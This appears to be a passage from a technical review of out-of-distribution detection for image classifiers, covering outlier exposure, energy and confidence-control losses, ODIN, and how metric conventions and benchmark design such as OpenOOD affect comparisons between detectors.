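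The auxiliary set must also exclude images of the classifier's own classes. The original recipe removed the exact CIFAR images from Tiny Images, but other photographs of dogs could remain, and the loss would train a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about them.

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset was withdrawn in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and images. The code repository for *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* offers a replacement, 300K Random Images, a subset of 300,000 that leaves out images with divisive metadata. It also leaves out images belonging to the CIFAR classes and to the classes of Places and LSUN, which often serve as OOD test data. Detectors that use the replacement are therefore trained on fewer scenes like those in the tests, and their results are not directly comparable with the original ones. The smaller size should not matter, given how well 50,000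 images worked.

### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

A team can also apply the outlier loss from the first epoch instead of adding it to a finished network. The original paper compared the two on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | Classification error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 5.16 | 34.94 |
| Fine-tuned with OE | 5.27 | 9.50 |
| Trained with OE from scratch | 4.26 | 6.15 |

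Training from scratch gave better detection and a more accurate classifier than fine-tuning, but the paper used fine-tuning for its main results because it takes less time and sometimes less GPU memory.

The gain in accuracy may not be typical. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with outliers for 100 epochs, and their accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 94.6% against 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 76.8% against 77.3% on CIFAR-100. The architecture and auxiliary images both differed from those in the original experiments.

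Training from scratch can also fail on small datasets. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) could not get it to converge stably with about 10,000 images of apple leaves. Starting from a trained classifier, with a lower learning rate and a warm-up period for classification, solved the problem. Even in fine-tuning, a large λ and a high learning rate together made predictions on in-distribution leaves collapse towards uniform. Engineers should therefore monitor in-distribution accuracy and confidence from the first epoch, since a low outlier loss may only mean that the network has become unsure about all inputs.

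### Keeping the network confident on familiar inputs

One response to this problem is to add a term that controls confidence on the training data. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their version OECC. Its loss is

L = mean_(x,y) [−log p_y(x)] + λ₁ · (A − mean_x [max_i p_i(x)])² + λ₂ · Σ_x′ Σ_i |1/N − p_i(x′)|

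A is the network's accuracy on its training data, which the engineer measures before fine-tuning. The λ₁ term keeps average confidence on familiar images close to that accuracy. The paper also describes the term as taking calibration into account, but training accuracy is usually higher than accuracy on new images, so a network whose confidence matches its training accuracy can still be overconfident on new images.

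The λ₂ term replaces OE's cross-entropy with the sum of absolute differences between the class probabilities and 1/N. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose it because it pulls every class probability towards the uniform value. However, its gradient is small for a very confident outlier until the confidence starts to fall. The sum for the parked airplane is 1.48, close to the maximum of 1.5 for four classes, where the curve is almost flat. The gradient for the truck logit is about 0.02, compared with 0.74 under OE, before either loss is weighted.

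OECC had an average FPR95 of 6.6% on CIFAR-10, against 9.5% for OE, and 28.9% on CIFAR-100, against 38.5%, over the same kinds of test data as the original OE results. The comparison favours OECC because its networks were fine-tuned for 15 and 30 epochs, while the OE networks were fine-tuned for 10. The next table shows what each term contributed, in percent.

| Trained on | Loss | FPR95 | Accuracy |
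|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy only | 34.9 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | With outlier term | 8.9 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | With both terms | 6.6 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy only | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | With outlier term | 26.8 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | With both terms | 28.9 | 73.1 |

Confidence control recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to the outlier term. It improved FPR95 on CIFAR-10 but made it slightly worse on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, plain OE trained from scratch did at least as well on both measures, with an FPR95 of 6.2% and an accuracy of 95.7%. OECC is therefore most relevant to teams that can only fine-tune. Papadopoulos and colleagues also combined OECC with detectors that use a network's internal features.

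### Training the energy score directly

Since OE's outlier loss ignores the overall level of the logits, it doesn't directly train the energy score, which depends on that level. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) fine-tunes a network to create a gap in energy between familiar inputs and outliers. With the energy score E as defined earlier, the extra loss is

L_energy = mean_x [max(0, m_in − E(x))²] + mean_x′ [max(0, E(x′) − m_out)²]

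The first term penalises familiar inputs only when their energy score is below the margin m_in, and the second penalises outliers only when their score is above the margin m_out. The full loss adds λ · L_energy to the usual cross-entropy. Papers that define energy with the opposite sign reverse the inequalities and the signs of the margins.

For example, let m_in be 8 and m_out be 3. The dog photograph has an energy score of 6.03 and a penalty of 3.9. The parked airplane, as an outlier, has a score of 6.01 and a penalty of 9.1. The flying airplane, with a score of 2.96, has no penalty even though its prediction is not flat. Conversely, an outlier whose four logits are all 6 already has the minimum OE loss, but its energy score is 7.39 and its penalty is 19.2. Energy fine-tuning would lower all four logits, which would not reduce the OE loss.

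The margins depend on the scale of a network's logits, so values from another system may not work for this one. Shah set m_in and m_out to the median energies of validation leaves and validation outliers before fine-tuning, so half of each group started on the wrong side of its margin.

### A test on plant disease

Shah compared these losses on a task closer to ordinary use. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The auxiliary set was only 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The OOD test images showed cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) in percent.

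| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 93.4 |
| OE | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Separate outlier class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |

Fine-tuning on a small set of outliers helped much more here than changing the score alone, which achieved very little. Energy fine-tuning did better than OE, most clearly on flowers, where FPR95 was 21.2% compared with 84.7%, but it lowered accuracy by about one point. Small differences are weak evidence because Shah does not report the spread across repeated runs, and gives the softmax baseline's AUROC on flowers as 0.58 in the text but 0.415 in the results table.

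The network in the last row had a sixth output for outliers and detected nearly all OOD inputs. Shah treats it as an upper limit because it learned from labelled OOD data, but OE and energy fine-tuning had the same information, since they used the same 1,600 images and also treated all of them as outliers.

That result is unlikely to generalise to broader classifiers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* found that a reject class was less competitive than ordinary outputs with OE. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, OE and a method that gives outliers their own class both had an AUROC of 94.8% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Apple leaves are probably easy to distinguish from everything else in Shah's tests because they look so different. For a system with such a narrow domain, a separate outlier class is a simple alternative to test first.

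### Softer labels for outliers

Wan and colleagues question OE's uniform target itself. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but OE trains the network to give both classes the same probability. Their method, AOE, uses a softened copy of the network's own prediction as the outlier's label:

q_T(x′) = softmax(f(x′)/T)

For the parked airplane, T = 4 gives the truck class a target of 0.58 and the other three classes 0.13 to 0.17. The temperature is a trainable number between 1 and 10, and AOE discards it after training, so scoring costs no more than with OE. The joint version of AOE learns the temperature and the weights together by minimising

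L = mean_(x,y) [−log p_y(x)] + α · mean_x′ [D(q_T(x′), U) + D(p(x′), q_T(x′))]

D measures the difference between two distributions, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first D term makes the softened label more uniform, and the second brings the prediction closer to that label. An alternating version updates the temperature T using only the first term. Raising T always makes the label more uniform, so that update never lowers T, which makes the upper limit of 10 important.

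Wan and colleagues support AOE with a theorem that sets an upper limit on the gap between the average scores of familiar inputs and outliers. They conclude that flattening outlier predictions too much reduces the gap, but the printed formula does not show this. Apart from its unspecified remainder, the limit is highest when every outlier has a perfectly flat prediction, which is OE's target. A higher upper limit also wouldn't guarantee a larger gap, so the support for AOE comes from its experiments.

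These results use the OpenOOD benchmark and ResNet-18 networks. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the MSP as the score and AOE in its joint version. For ImageNet-200, the outliers come from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K.

| Trained on | Near-OOD, ordinary training | Near-OOD, OE | Near-OOD, AOE | Far-OOD, ordinary training | Far-OOD, OE | Far-OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
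| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

AOE's clearest advantage over OE is on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where it lowered FPR95 from 54.8% to 46.1%. Much of that gain seems specific to the ResNet-18. With a Wide ResNet, OE already had an FPR95 of 36.3%, and AOE lowered it only to 35.0%. It is also unclear whether the gain comes from preserving resemblances between classes. Random soft labels, which don't encode these resemblances, reached 50.2% on the ResNet-18, about half of the improvement, although results varied by more than 4 points between runs. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that AOE helps less when the outliers are far from the training classes, because its labels then become nearly uniform.

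In the CIFAR-100 row, OE raised near-OOD AUROC by 8 points and far-OOD AUROC by less than 4, although near-OOD data should be harder. The near-OOD test sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the auxiliary images come from other classes in the same source as Tiny ImageNet. The detector would average 88.3% if it separated Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly and reached only about 77% on CIFAR-10, close to the original study's 75.7%. The auxiliary and test sets share no classes, but their images may look similar enough to make the test easier.

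OE helped much less on ImageNet-200. It raised near-OOD AUROC by about one point but lowered far-OOD AUROC by about two, and AOE recovered only half of that loss. OE also reduced FPR95 slightly, from 54.8% to 52.6% on near-OOD data and from 35.4% to 35.2% on far-OOD data. T2FNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, reached a far-OOD AUROC of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 25.3%, both much better than either outlier method achieved. The large gains in the CIFAR experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much OE will help a classifier of larger, more varied photographs, even when the auxiliary set contains 800 classes of real images.

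## Comparing detectors on equal terms

ODIN's best-known FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 4.3%, and OE's average is 9.5%. The two papers used different networks and test images and defined FPR95 differently, so these figures don't show that ODIN is the better detector. Such mismatches are common. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent choice.

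### Two meanings of FPR95

Liang and colleagues report the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports the share of in-distribution examples that the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of OOD examples.

Suppose a detector's scores for in-distribution inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its scores for OOD inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In any normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

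- Under ODIN's convention, the threshold is 2 − 1.645 × 0.5, or 1.18. About 12% of OOD scores lie above it, so FPR95 is 12%.
- Under OE's convention, the threshold is 0 + 1.645 × 1, or 1.645. About 24% of in-distribution scores lie below it, so FPR95 is 24%.

AUROC is 96% either way. For two normal distributions, it is

AUROC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that gives Φ(1.79), or 0.96.

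The convention can even determine which detector ranks higher. Let A be the detector above, and let B have the same means but swapped standard deviations, 1 for in-distribution scores and 0.5 for OOD scores.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95, ODIN's convention | FPR95, OE's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 12% | 24% |
| B | 96% | 24% | 12% |

Without the underlying scores, a reader can't convert one figure into the other and can tell only which side of 5% the converted figure would fall on. A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs and less than 5% of OOD inputs can catch 95% of OOD inputs with at most 5% false alarms. ODIN's 4.3% would therefore stay at or below 5% under OE's convention, but the MSP's 34.7% on the same images could become almost any figure above 5%.

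ODIN's convention matches how an operator sets a threshold. OE's convention is useful for questions such as how many false alarms a hospital must tolerate to catch 95% of unfamiliar scans. Either is fair if every detector in the comparison uses it.

Liang and colleagues also report a detection error, defined as 0.5 × (1 − TPR) + 0.5 × FPR at a true positive rate of 95%. Because the TPR is fixed, this error depends only on the FPR, so it is not additional evidence that one detector beats another. An FPR95 of 34.7%, for example, always gives an error of about 19.9%.

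### AUPR depends on the share of outliers

AUPR is harder to compare because it changes with the mix of test data. When OOD is the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. At any threshold, a detector that scores inputs at random has a precision equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test set, so that share is the chance level for AUPR.

ODIN's tests used roughly equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, so chance AUPR was about 50%. The OE experiments used one OOD example for every five in-distribution ones, so chance AUPR was about 17%. The OE paper's AUPR of 59.2% for a plain CIFAR-10 network is therefore much better than chance, although the same figure would be poor in a balanced test.

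Detector A's precision depends on the ratio of in-distribution to OOD inputs, even though the detector itself doesn't change. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs, it flags 24% of in-distribution inputs. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, it raises 950 correct alarms and about 240 false ones, for a precision of 80%. With 5,000 in-distribution inputs and the same 1,000 OOD inputs, false alarms rise to about 1,200 and precision falls to 44%.

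The effect is large in real benchmarks too. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists AUPR for an ImageNet-1K network on two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD, SSB-hard with 49,000 images and NINCO with 5,879. The in-distribution test set has 45,000. The MSP did better on NINCO by AUROC, with 80.0% against 72.1% on SSB-hard, but its AUPR was 31.2% on NINCO and 70.3% on SSB-hard. Most of that gap comes from the chance levels, which are about 12% for NINCO and 52% for SSB-hard. Averaging AUPR over such sets mixes the difficulty of the images with the size of the sets.

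### What the test images contain

Liang and colleagues cropped or resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images to 32×32 pixels. The resulting images can differ from CIFAR images in ways unrelated to unfamiliar classes. A crop may show only part of an object, and a badly shrunk photograph may have jagged edges.

Zhang and colleagues exclude the shrunken versions from OpenOOD because, they argue, the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. They cite the 2020 paper by Tack and colleagues that introduced the CSI detector. Detection wasn't trivial for the MSP, which let through more than 80% of the shrunken images from both collections when used with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. The more serious risk is that a new detector responds to the artefacts when the MSP doesn't, so that its gain looks like better recognition of unfamiliar objects.

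Generalized ODIN, the classifier with a learned divisor from Hsu and colleagues, may be an example. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 4.2% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 52.6% for the MSP. OpenOOD's near-OOD group for CIFAR-10 is also half Tiny ImageNet, but not the excluded version. On that group, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.1% for Generalized ODIN and 88.0% for the MSP. The small gain is consistent with an artefact problem but doesn't prove one, because the architectures and tuning also differed.

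A second problem is contamination, where an OOD test set contains pictures of the training classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Without this cleaning, correctly accepting a familiar object would count as an error.

Modest contamination can distort FPR95 even for a perfect detector, one that scores every genuine outlier below every familiar image, if the contaminating images are typical of the training classes.

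| Share of the OOD set that is really familiar | FPR95, ODIN's convention | FPR95, OE's convention | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.8% | 0% | 98% |
| 6% | 5.7% | 16.7% | 97% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 50% | 95% |

When the OOD set contains familiar images, ODIN's convention counts 95% of them as errors, so FPR95 rises gradually with contamination. OE's convention requires the detector to flag 95% of the OOD set. If 10% of that set is familiar images, a detector that flags every genuine outlier must also flag half of the familiar images to reach 95%, and it then flags half of the in-distribution test set too. An unexpectedly high FPR95 alongside a high AUROC is therefore a reason to inspect the OOD images.

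Results also depend on the in-distribution test images. Standard tests contain few blurred or otherwise altered pictures of the training classes. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test adds corrupted photographs, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs of the same classes. On ImageNet-1K, these additions lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 points. Guglielmo and Masana list an average AUROC of 67.7% for the MSP and 68.3% for ODIN in this test, compared with 81.6% and 83.6% in the standard one. A team that expects poor lighting or cheap cameras should include such images, because a detector that does well on clean photographs may mainly be flagging poor image quality.

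### Keeping the outlier sets apart

A fair test of outlier exposure needs three separate outlier sets: one for training, one for choosing settings, and one for the final test. OpenOOD v1.5 specifies all three in advance.

| Trained on | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Training outliers | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
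| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same as for CIFAR-10 | Same as for CIFAR-10 | Same as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | Same as for ImageNet-200 | None | Same as for ImageNet-200 |

Zhang and colleagues built the CIFAR training outliers from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, after removing 203 that were related to the CIFAR classes. They provide no outlier training set for ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test sets.

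The rule is that training and test outliers share no categories. This is stricter than removing duplicate images, which is what the original OE experiments did. Their auxiliary set, 80 Million Tiny Images, is the source of both CIFAR datasets, so it may still have contained many other pictures of CIFAR-100's classes. OE's improvement at detecting CIFAR-100 images as outliers to CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't cleanly show that it works on unseen kinds of object. Training and test outliers also shared categories in the first version of OpenOOD, which Zhang and colleagues say silently turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

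The outlier sets can be related even when their categories are separate. Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's high near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between OE's training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, and conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. The validation outliers also share a source with one test set in each benchmark, so tuning under these rules uses some information about the test outliers. Results are likely to be somewhat worse for an engineer who lacks that information.

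The labels near-OOD and far-OOD also need care because they were defined differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by content, putting images of objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. For ImageNet, the variety of classes made that difficult, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD data are therefore harder than far-OOD data on ImageNet partly by construction. On CIFAR-100, the MSP had a lower AUROC on the far group (77.8%) than on the near group (80.3%).

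Averaging over all datasets gives the far group more weight, because it has three or four datasets and the near group has two. Results for the two groups should stay separate, particularly for a detector like ODIN that does much better on one group than the other.

### ODIN and the MSP under shared rules

For every post-training detector, OpenOOD chooses the setting with the highest AUROC on the validation images and applies it to all the test sets. This removes the advantage ODIN had when Liang and colleagues tuned it separately on images from each test set. The table compares ODIN with the MSP and with a softmax score whose temperature comes from ordinary calibration. The AUROC figures are from Zhang and colleagues. The FPR95 figures, from Guglielmo and Masana, are averages over all the test sets and use OE's convention. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 networks are ResNet-18s, and the ImageNet-1K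 network is a ResNet-50. All values are percentages.

| Trained on | Measure | MSP | Calibrated temperature | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD AUROC | 88.0 | 88.1 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD AUROC | 90.7 | 91.0 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD AUROC | 80.3 | 80.9 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD AUROC | 77.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
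| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD AUROC | 83.3 | 83.7 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD AUROC | 90.1 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | FPR95 | 43.2 | 42.3 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near-OOD AUROC | 76.0 | 77.1 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far-OOD AUROC | 85.2 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | FPR95 | 57.1 | 53.8 | 55.4 |

ODIN's large advantage over the MSP disappears under these rules. Its AUROC is lower than the MSP's on near-OOD data in all four benchmarks and higher on far-OOD data in three of them. Across individual pairs of training and test datasets, ODIN has the higher AUROC on 10 of the 14 far-OOD pairs and none of the eight near-OOD pairs. Its FPR95 is better only on ImageNet-1K.

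The CIFAR-10 result is the most surprising, since ODIN first succeeded on that dataset. The largest reversal is on SVHN's house numbers, where ODIN's FPR95 is 68.6% and the MSP's is 25.8%. Liang and colleagues tested different OOD sets on different architectures, which may explain part of the change. OpenOOD's grid also omits ε = 0, which may explain more. The benchmark shows that ODIN with its standard search is unreliable, but it doesn't show that a high temperature without perturbation would do as badly.

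Scaling by the mild calibrated temperature gives a higher AUROC than the MSP in all eight comparisons. The gains are small, from less than 0.1 to 2.3 points, but the method requires no outliers or gradients. On a ResNet-18, Guglielmo and Masana measured an average of 89.3 milliseconds per batch for ODIN, nearly five times the energy score's 18.4.

These tables do not independently confirm one another. Guglielmo and Masana include results from OpenOOD's public leaderboard, and their averages for MSP and ODIN match the AUROC figures from Zhang and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 figures that Liang, Hou and colleagues give for a ResNet-50 are also identical to the leaderboard's ResNet-18 results, so they are probably the same measurements.

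### The same detector on different networks

A shared benchmark still tests detectors only on the networks it includes. Guglielmo and Masana studied detectors that edit the activations just before the final layer and then compute an energy score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, SCALE rescales all of them, and ASH-S rescales the larger ones and sets the rest to zero. The table gives average AUROC in percent for networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

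| Network | Energy alone | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.4 | 80.9 | 26.9 | 65.2 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 72.4 | 79.1 | 22.7 | 68.6 |

SCALE is the best of these detectors on the ResNet-50 but worse than the plain energy score on the EfficientNet and the transformer. ASH-S has an AUROC far below 50% on two networks, so it usually ranks OOD images above familiar ones.

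Negative activations cause much of the trouble. SCALE and ASH-S multiply activations by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. The final block of a ResNet replaces negative values with zero, so r is always at least 1. For the activations (4, 3, 1, 0), with the top two counted as the largest, r is 8/7 and the factor is about 3.1. For (4, 3, −2, −4), the top two are the same, but r is only 1/7 and the factor is about 1.2. With more negative values, r can fall below zero, and the multiplication then shrinks the activations it was meant to enlarge.

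Guglielmo and Masana propose a detector called Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) to avoid this problem. It sorts the activations and replaces each one with the average value at that rank for in-distribution images. Its AUROC was 86.6% on the ResNet-50, 84.9% on the ConvNeXt-B and 81.5% on the transformer. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, it had the best FPR95 in seven and the best AUROC in five.

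The effect of RAS also depends on the score that follows it, so a component that helps one detector may not help another, even on the same network. RAS raised the energy score's AUROC on all four OpenOOD benchmarks, but the appendix shows that it lowered the MSP's AUROC on all four, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The main text nevertheless describes a consistent improvement regardless of the scoring method.

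The comparisons on EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and the transformer leave out ODIN, so the activation-editing results are not direct evidence about it. But the ranking of simple scores also changes between networks. The energy score beat the MSP on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 84.0% against 81.6%, and lost to it on the transformer, with 72.4% against 81.0%. A team should test a detector on the network it plans to deploy, which may differ from the benchmark network in its architecture and in whether it was trained with outlier exposure.

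### A four-cell test for stacking

Testing whether a post-training detector stacks with OE takes two networks and two scores. The following FPR95 values are invented.

| | MSP | Post-training detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 35% | 20% |
| Network after OE | 10% | 8% |

Three different claims can follow from these four numbers:

- **The combination beats OE alone.** The detector lowers FPR95 from 10% to 8% on the network after OE. This is the comparison that shows stacking.
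- **The combination beats the detector alone.** FPR95 falls from 20% to 8%, but OE could be responsible for all of it. If the combination had scored 12%, this claim would still be true even though the detector had made the OE network worse.
- **The gains add up.** Alone, the detector saves 15 points and OE saves 25. Additive gains would give 35 − 15 − 25, or −5%, which is impossible.

In this example, the detector still helps after OE, but its gain falls from 15 points to 2. Comparing proportional reductions is fairer when there is little error left to remove. The detector eliminates 43% of the errors on the plain network but only 20% after OE, where a 43% reduction would have brought FPR95 down to 5.7%. The gains therefore partly overlap whether measured in points or proportions, and the two points may or may not justify running the detector.

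Published tests often leave out a relevant combination of methods. The OE paper applied its method to the confidence branch, an extra output that learns to estimate how reliable a network's prediction is. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 49.3% for the MSP, 38.7% for the branch and 20.8% for the branch after OE. OE therefore improved the branch, but we can't tell from these results whether the branch improves on OE alone, because the comparison doesn't include the MSP after ordinary OE on the same network. The paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment gave 9.5% for that combination, but on a separately trained network.

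OpenOOD reports results with neither ODIN nor OE, with ODIN alone and with OE alone, but not with ODIN on a network trained with OE. It does test all four combinations for augmentation methods and ASH. These two examples on ImageNet-1K give AUROC in percent.

| Augmentation and test data | Plain network, MSP | Plain network, ASH | With augmentation, MSP | With augmentation, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
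| AugMix, near-OOD | 76.0 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 82.2 |
| PixMix, far-OOD | 85.2 | 95.7 | 85.6 | 92.2 |

With AugMix, the combination beats either change alone and exceeds the 79.6% expected if the gains added up. With PixMix, adding ASH raises AUROC by 6.5 points, but the result is still 3.6 points worse than ASH on the plain network, so a team that wants only the best far-OOD detection would do better without PixMix. Zhang and colleagues describe augmentation and post-training detectors as complementary, which fits the AugMix result better than the PixMix one. The ImageNet-1K results come from single training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

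### Controls for the test

The two networks should differ only in their exposure to outliers, and both detectors should get the same chance to work well on each.

**The comparison should use the same starting weights and several seeds.** Each OE network should start as a copy of the plain network it is compared with. Both detectors should score the same images on the same networks, so that the gain can be measured for each seed. Suppose that three OE networks have FPR95 values of 8%, 10% and 12% with the MSP and 6.5%, 8% and 9.5% with the new detector. The averages are 10% and 8%. The MSP results range over 4 percentage points, twice the average gain, but the new detector has the lower FPR95 on all three networks. The same gain would be much harder to see if the two detectors were tested on unrelated networks.

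The detector should be retuned after OE, because fine-tuning changes the size and spread of the logits, and a temperature or step size chosen for the plain network may no longer suit the new one. The search should use the same grid and validation outliers for both networks and include plain MSP as an option. The auxiliary outliers are a poor choice for validation because the OE network has already learned to flag them, so almost every setting may look equally good.

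The original OE recipe trains the network for ten more epochs on both labelled images and outliers. For the plain row of the table, a copy of the network should be trained for the same ten epochs, at the same learning rates, without the outliers. Otherwise, part of OE's apparent gain could come from longer training. This control does not affect the comparison between 10% and 8%, which uses one network, but it can change the estimate of how far the two gains overlap. If the engineer picks the best checkpoint using validation outliers, as OpenOOD does, both networks need the same selection rule.

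**In-distribution accuracy.** In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tested OE on three datasets and found that it lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points. UDG, another method that trains on outlier data, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%. AUROC does not measure this loss, so a comparison should also report accuracy on all in-distribution images. It should include accuracy on the images that the detector accepts as well, to show how reliable the remaining labels are.

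## Softmax-based scores on networks fine-tuned with outliers

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a network to give unfamiliar inputs low softmax scores, and ODIN is applied after training for the same purpose, so how much ODIN can add depends on how far OE falls short. ODIN's two parts should be considered separately because temperature scaling works only on the logits, while input perturbation also depends on how the logits change with the image.

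### What theory predicts for temperature

Suppose OE succeeds completely on some unfamiliar input, so that the network gives every class the same probability. All N logits then equal some constant c, and the softmax score at temperature T is

S(x; T) = exp(c/T) / (N · exp(c/T)) = 1/N

If a network assigns equal probability to all N classes, the input's score is 1/N, the lowest possible, at every temperature. Temperature scaling can therefore improve detection only where OE generalises imperfectly, leaving some unfamiliar inputs with uneven predictions.

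The OE loss suggests what those uneven predictions look like. Let a(x) be the density of labelled training images at x, b(x) the density of auxiliary outliers, and q_i(x) the share of the labelled images at x that belong to class i. A network flexible enough to minimise the loss separately at every point would predict

p_i(x) = (1 − w(x)) · q_i(x) + w(x)/N

w(x) = λ · b(x) / (a(x) + λ · b(x))

The weight w is 0 where x resembles only the labelled images and 1 where it resembles only the outliers. An ideal detector would rank inputs by w alone. The MSP also falls when q splits between two familiar classes, so it mixes w with uncertainty about the label. Classes unrelated to the image have a q_i near zero, so each gets a probability of about w/N. These small probabilities hardly affect the MSP but strongly affect the mean logit gap U1, which determines how a high-temperature softmax ranks inputs.

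This example uses a ten-class network, two images from earlier sections and invented values of w. The sofa picture fits the cat and dog classes equally well, and the parked airplane fits only the truck class.

| Image | w | MSP | U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog on one sofa (in-distribution) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 4.89 |
| An airplane on a runway (OOD) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 2.77 |

The MSP ranks the airplane higher, and U1 corrects the order. A high temperature could therefore help after OE, particularly on a network with many classes, most of which are irrelevant to any one image.

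This argument doesn't guarantee a gain. Real networks only approximate the minimum of the loss, and for a kind of object missing from the auxiliary set, the prediction depends on how the network generalises. U1 can fail even in the idealised case. A familiar picture with w = 0.02 that fits eight of the ten classes equally well has a U1 of 0.92, well below the airplane's. With two classes, temperature still can't change the ranking, however the network is trained.

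### Why the effect of perturbation stays open

At a high temperature, ODIN's step raises U1, the average gap between the largest logit and the others, by about ε times the L1 norm of U1's gradient with respect to the image. This gradient can be small or large where the prediction is flat, because logits that are equal for one image can separate quickly when the image changes slightly.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the sofa picture has a gradient norm of 1,000, so the step raises its U1 from 4.89 to 5.89. An outlier with perfectly flat outputs and a norm of 500 would rise from 0 to 0.5 and remain easy to detect. With a norm of 6,000, it would rise to 6, above the sofa picture, and the perturbation would undo what OE had achieved.

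OE's loss contains no term for input gradients, but fine-tuning changes them anyway, for familiar images as well as outliers. Liang and colleagues measured larger gradients for familiar images on ordinary networks, and fine-tuning may strengthen, weaken or reverse this difference.

Some evidence suggests that training with outliers increases the difference between a network's gradients on familiar and unfamiliar images. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained networks with a forerunner of OE and drew guided gradient maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the predicted class. An ordinary network produced sharp maps for both familiar and unfamiliar images. After training with outliers, only familiar images produced sharp maps, and for a classifier of house numbers the gradients on unfamiliar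 images almost vanished.

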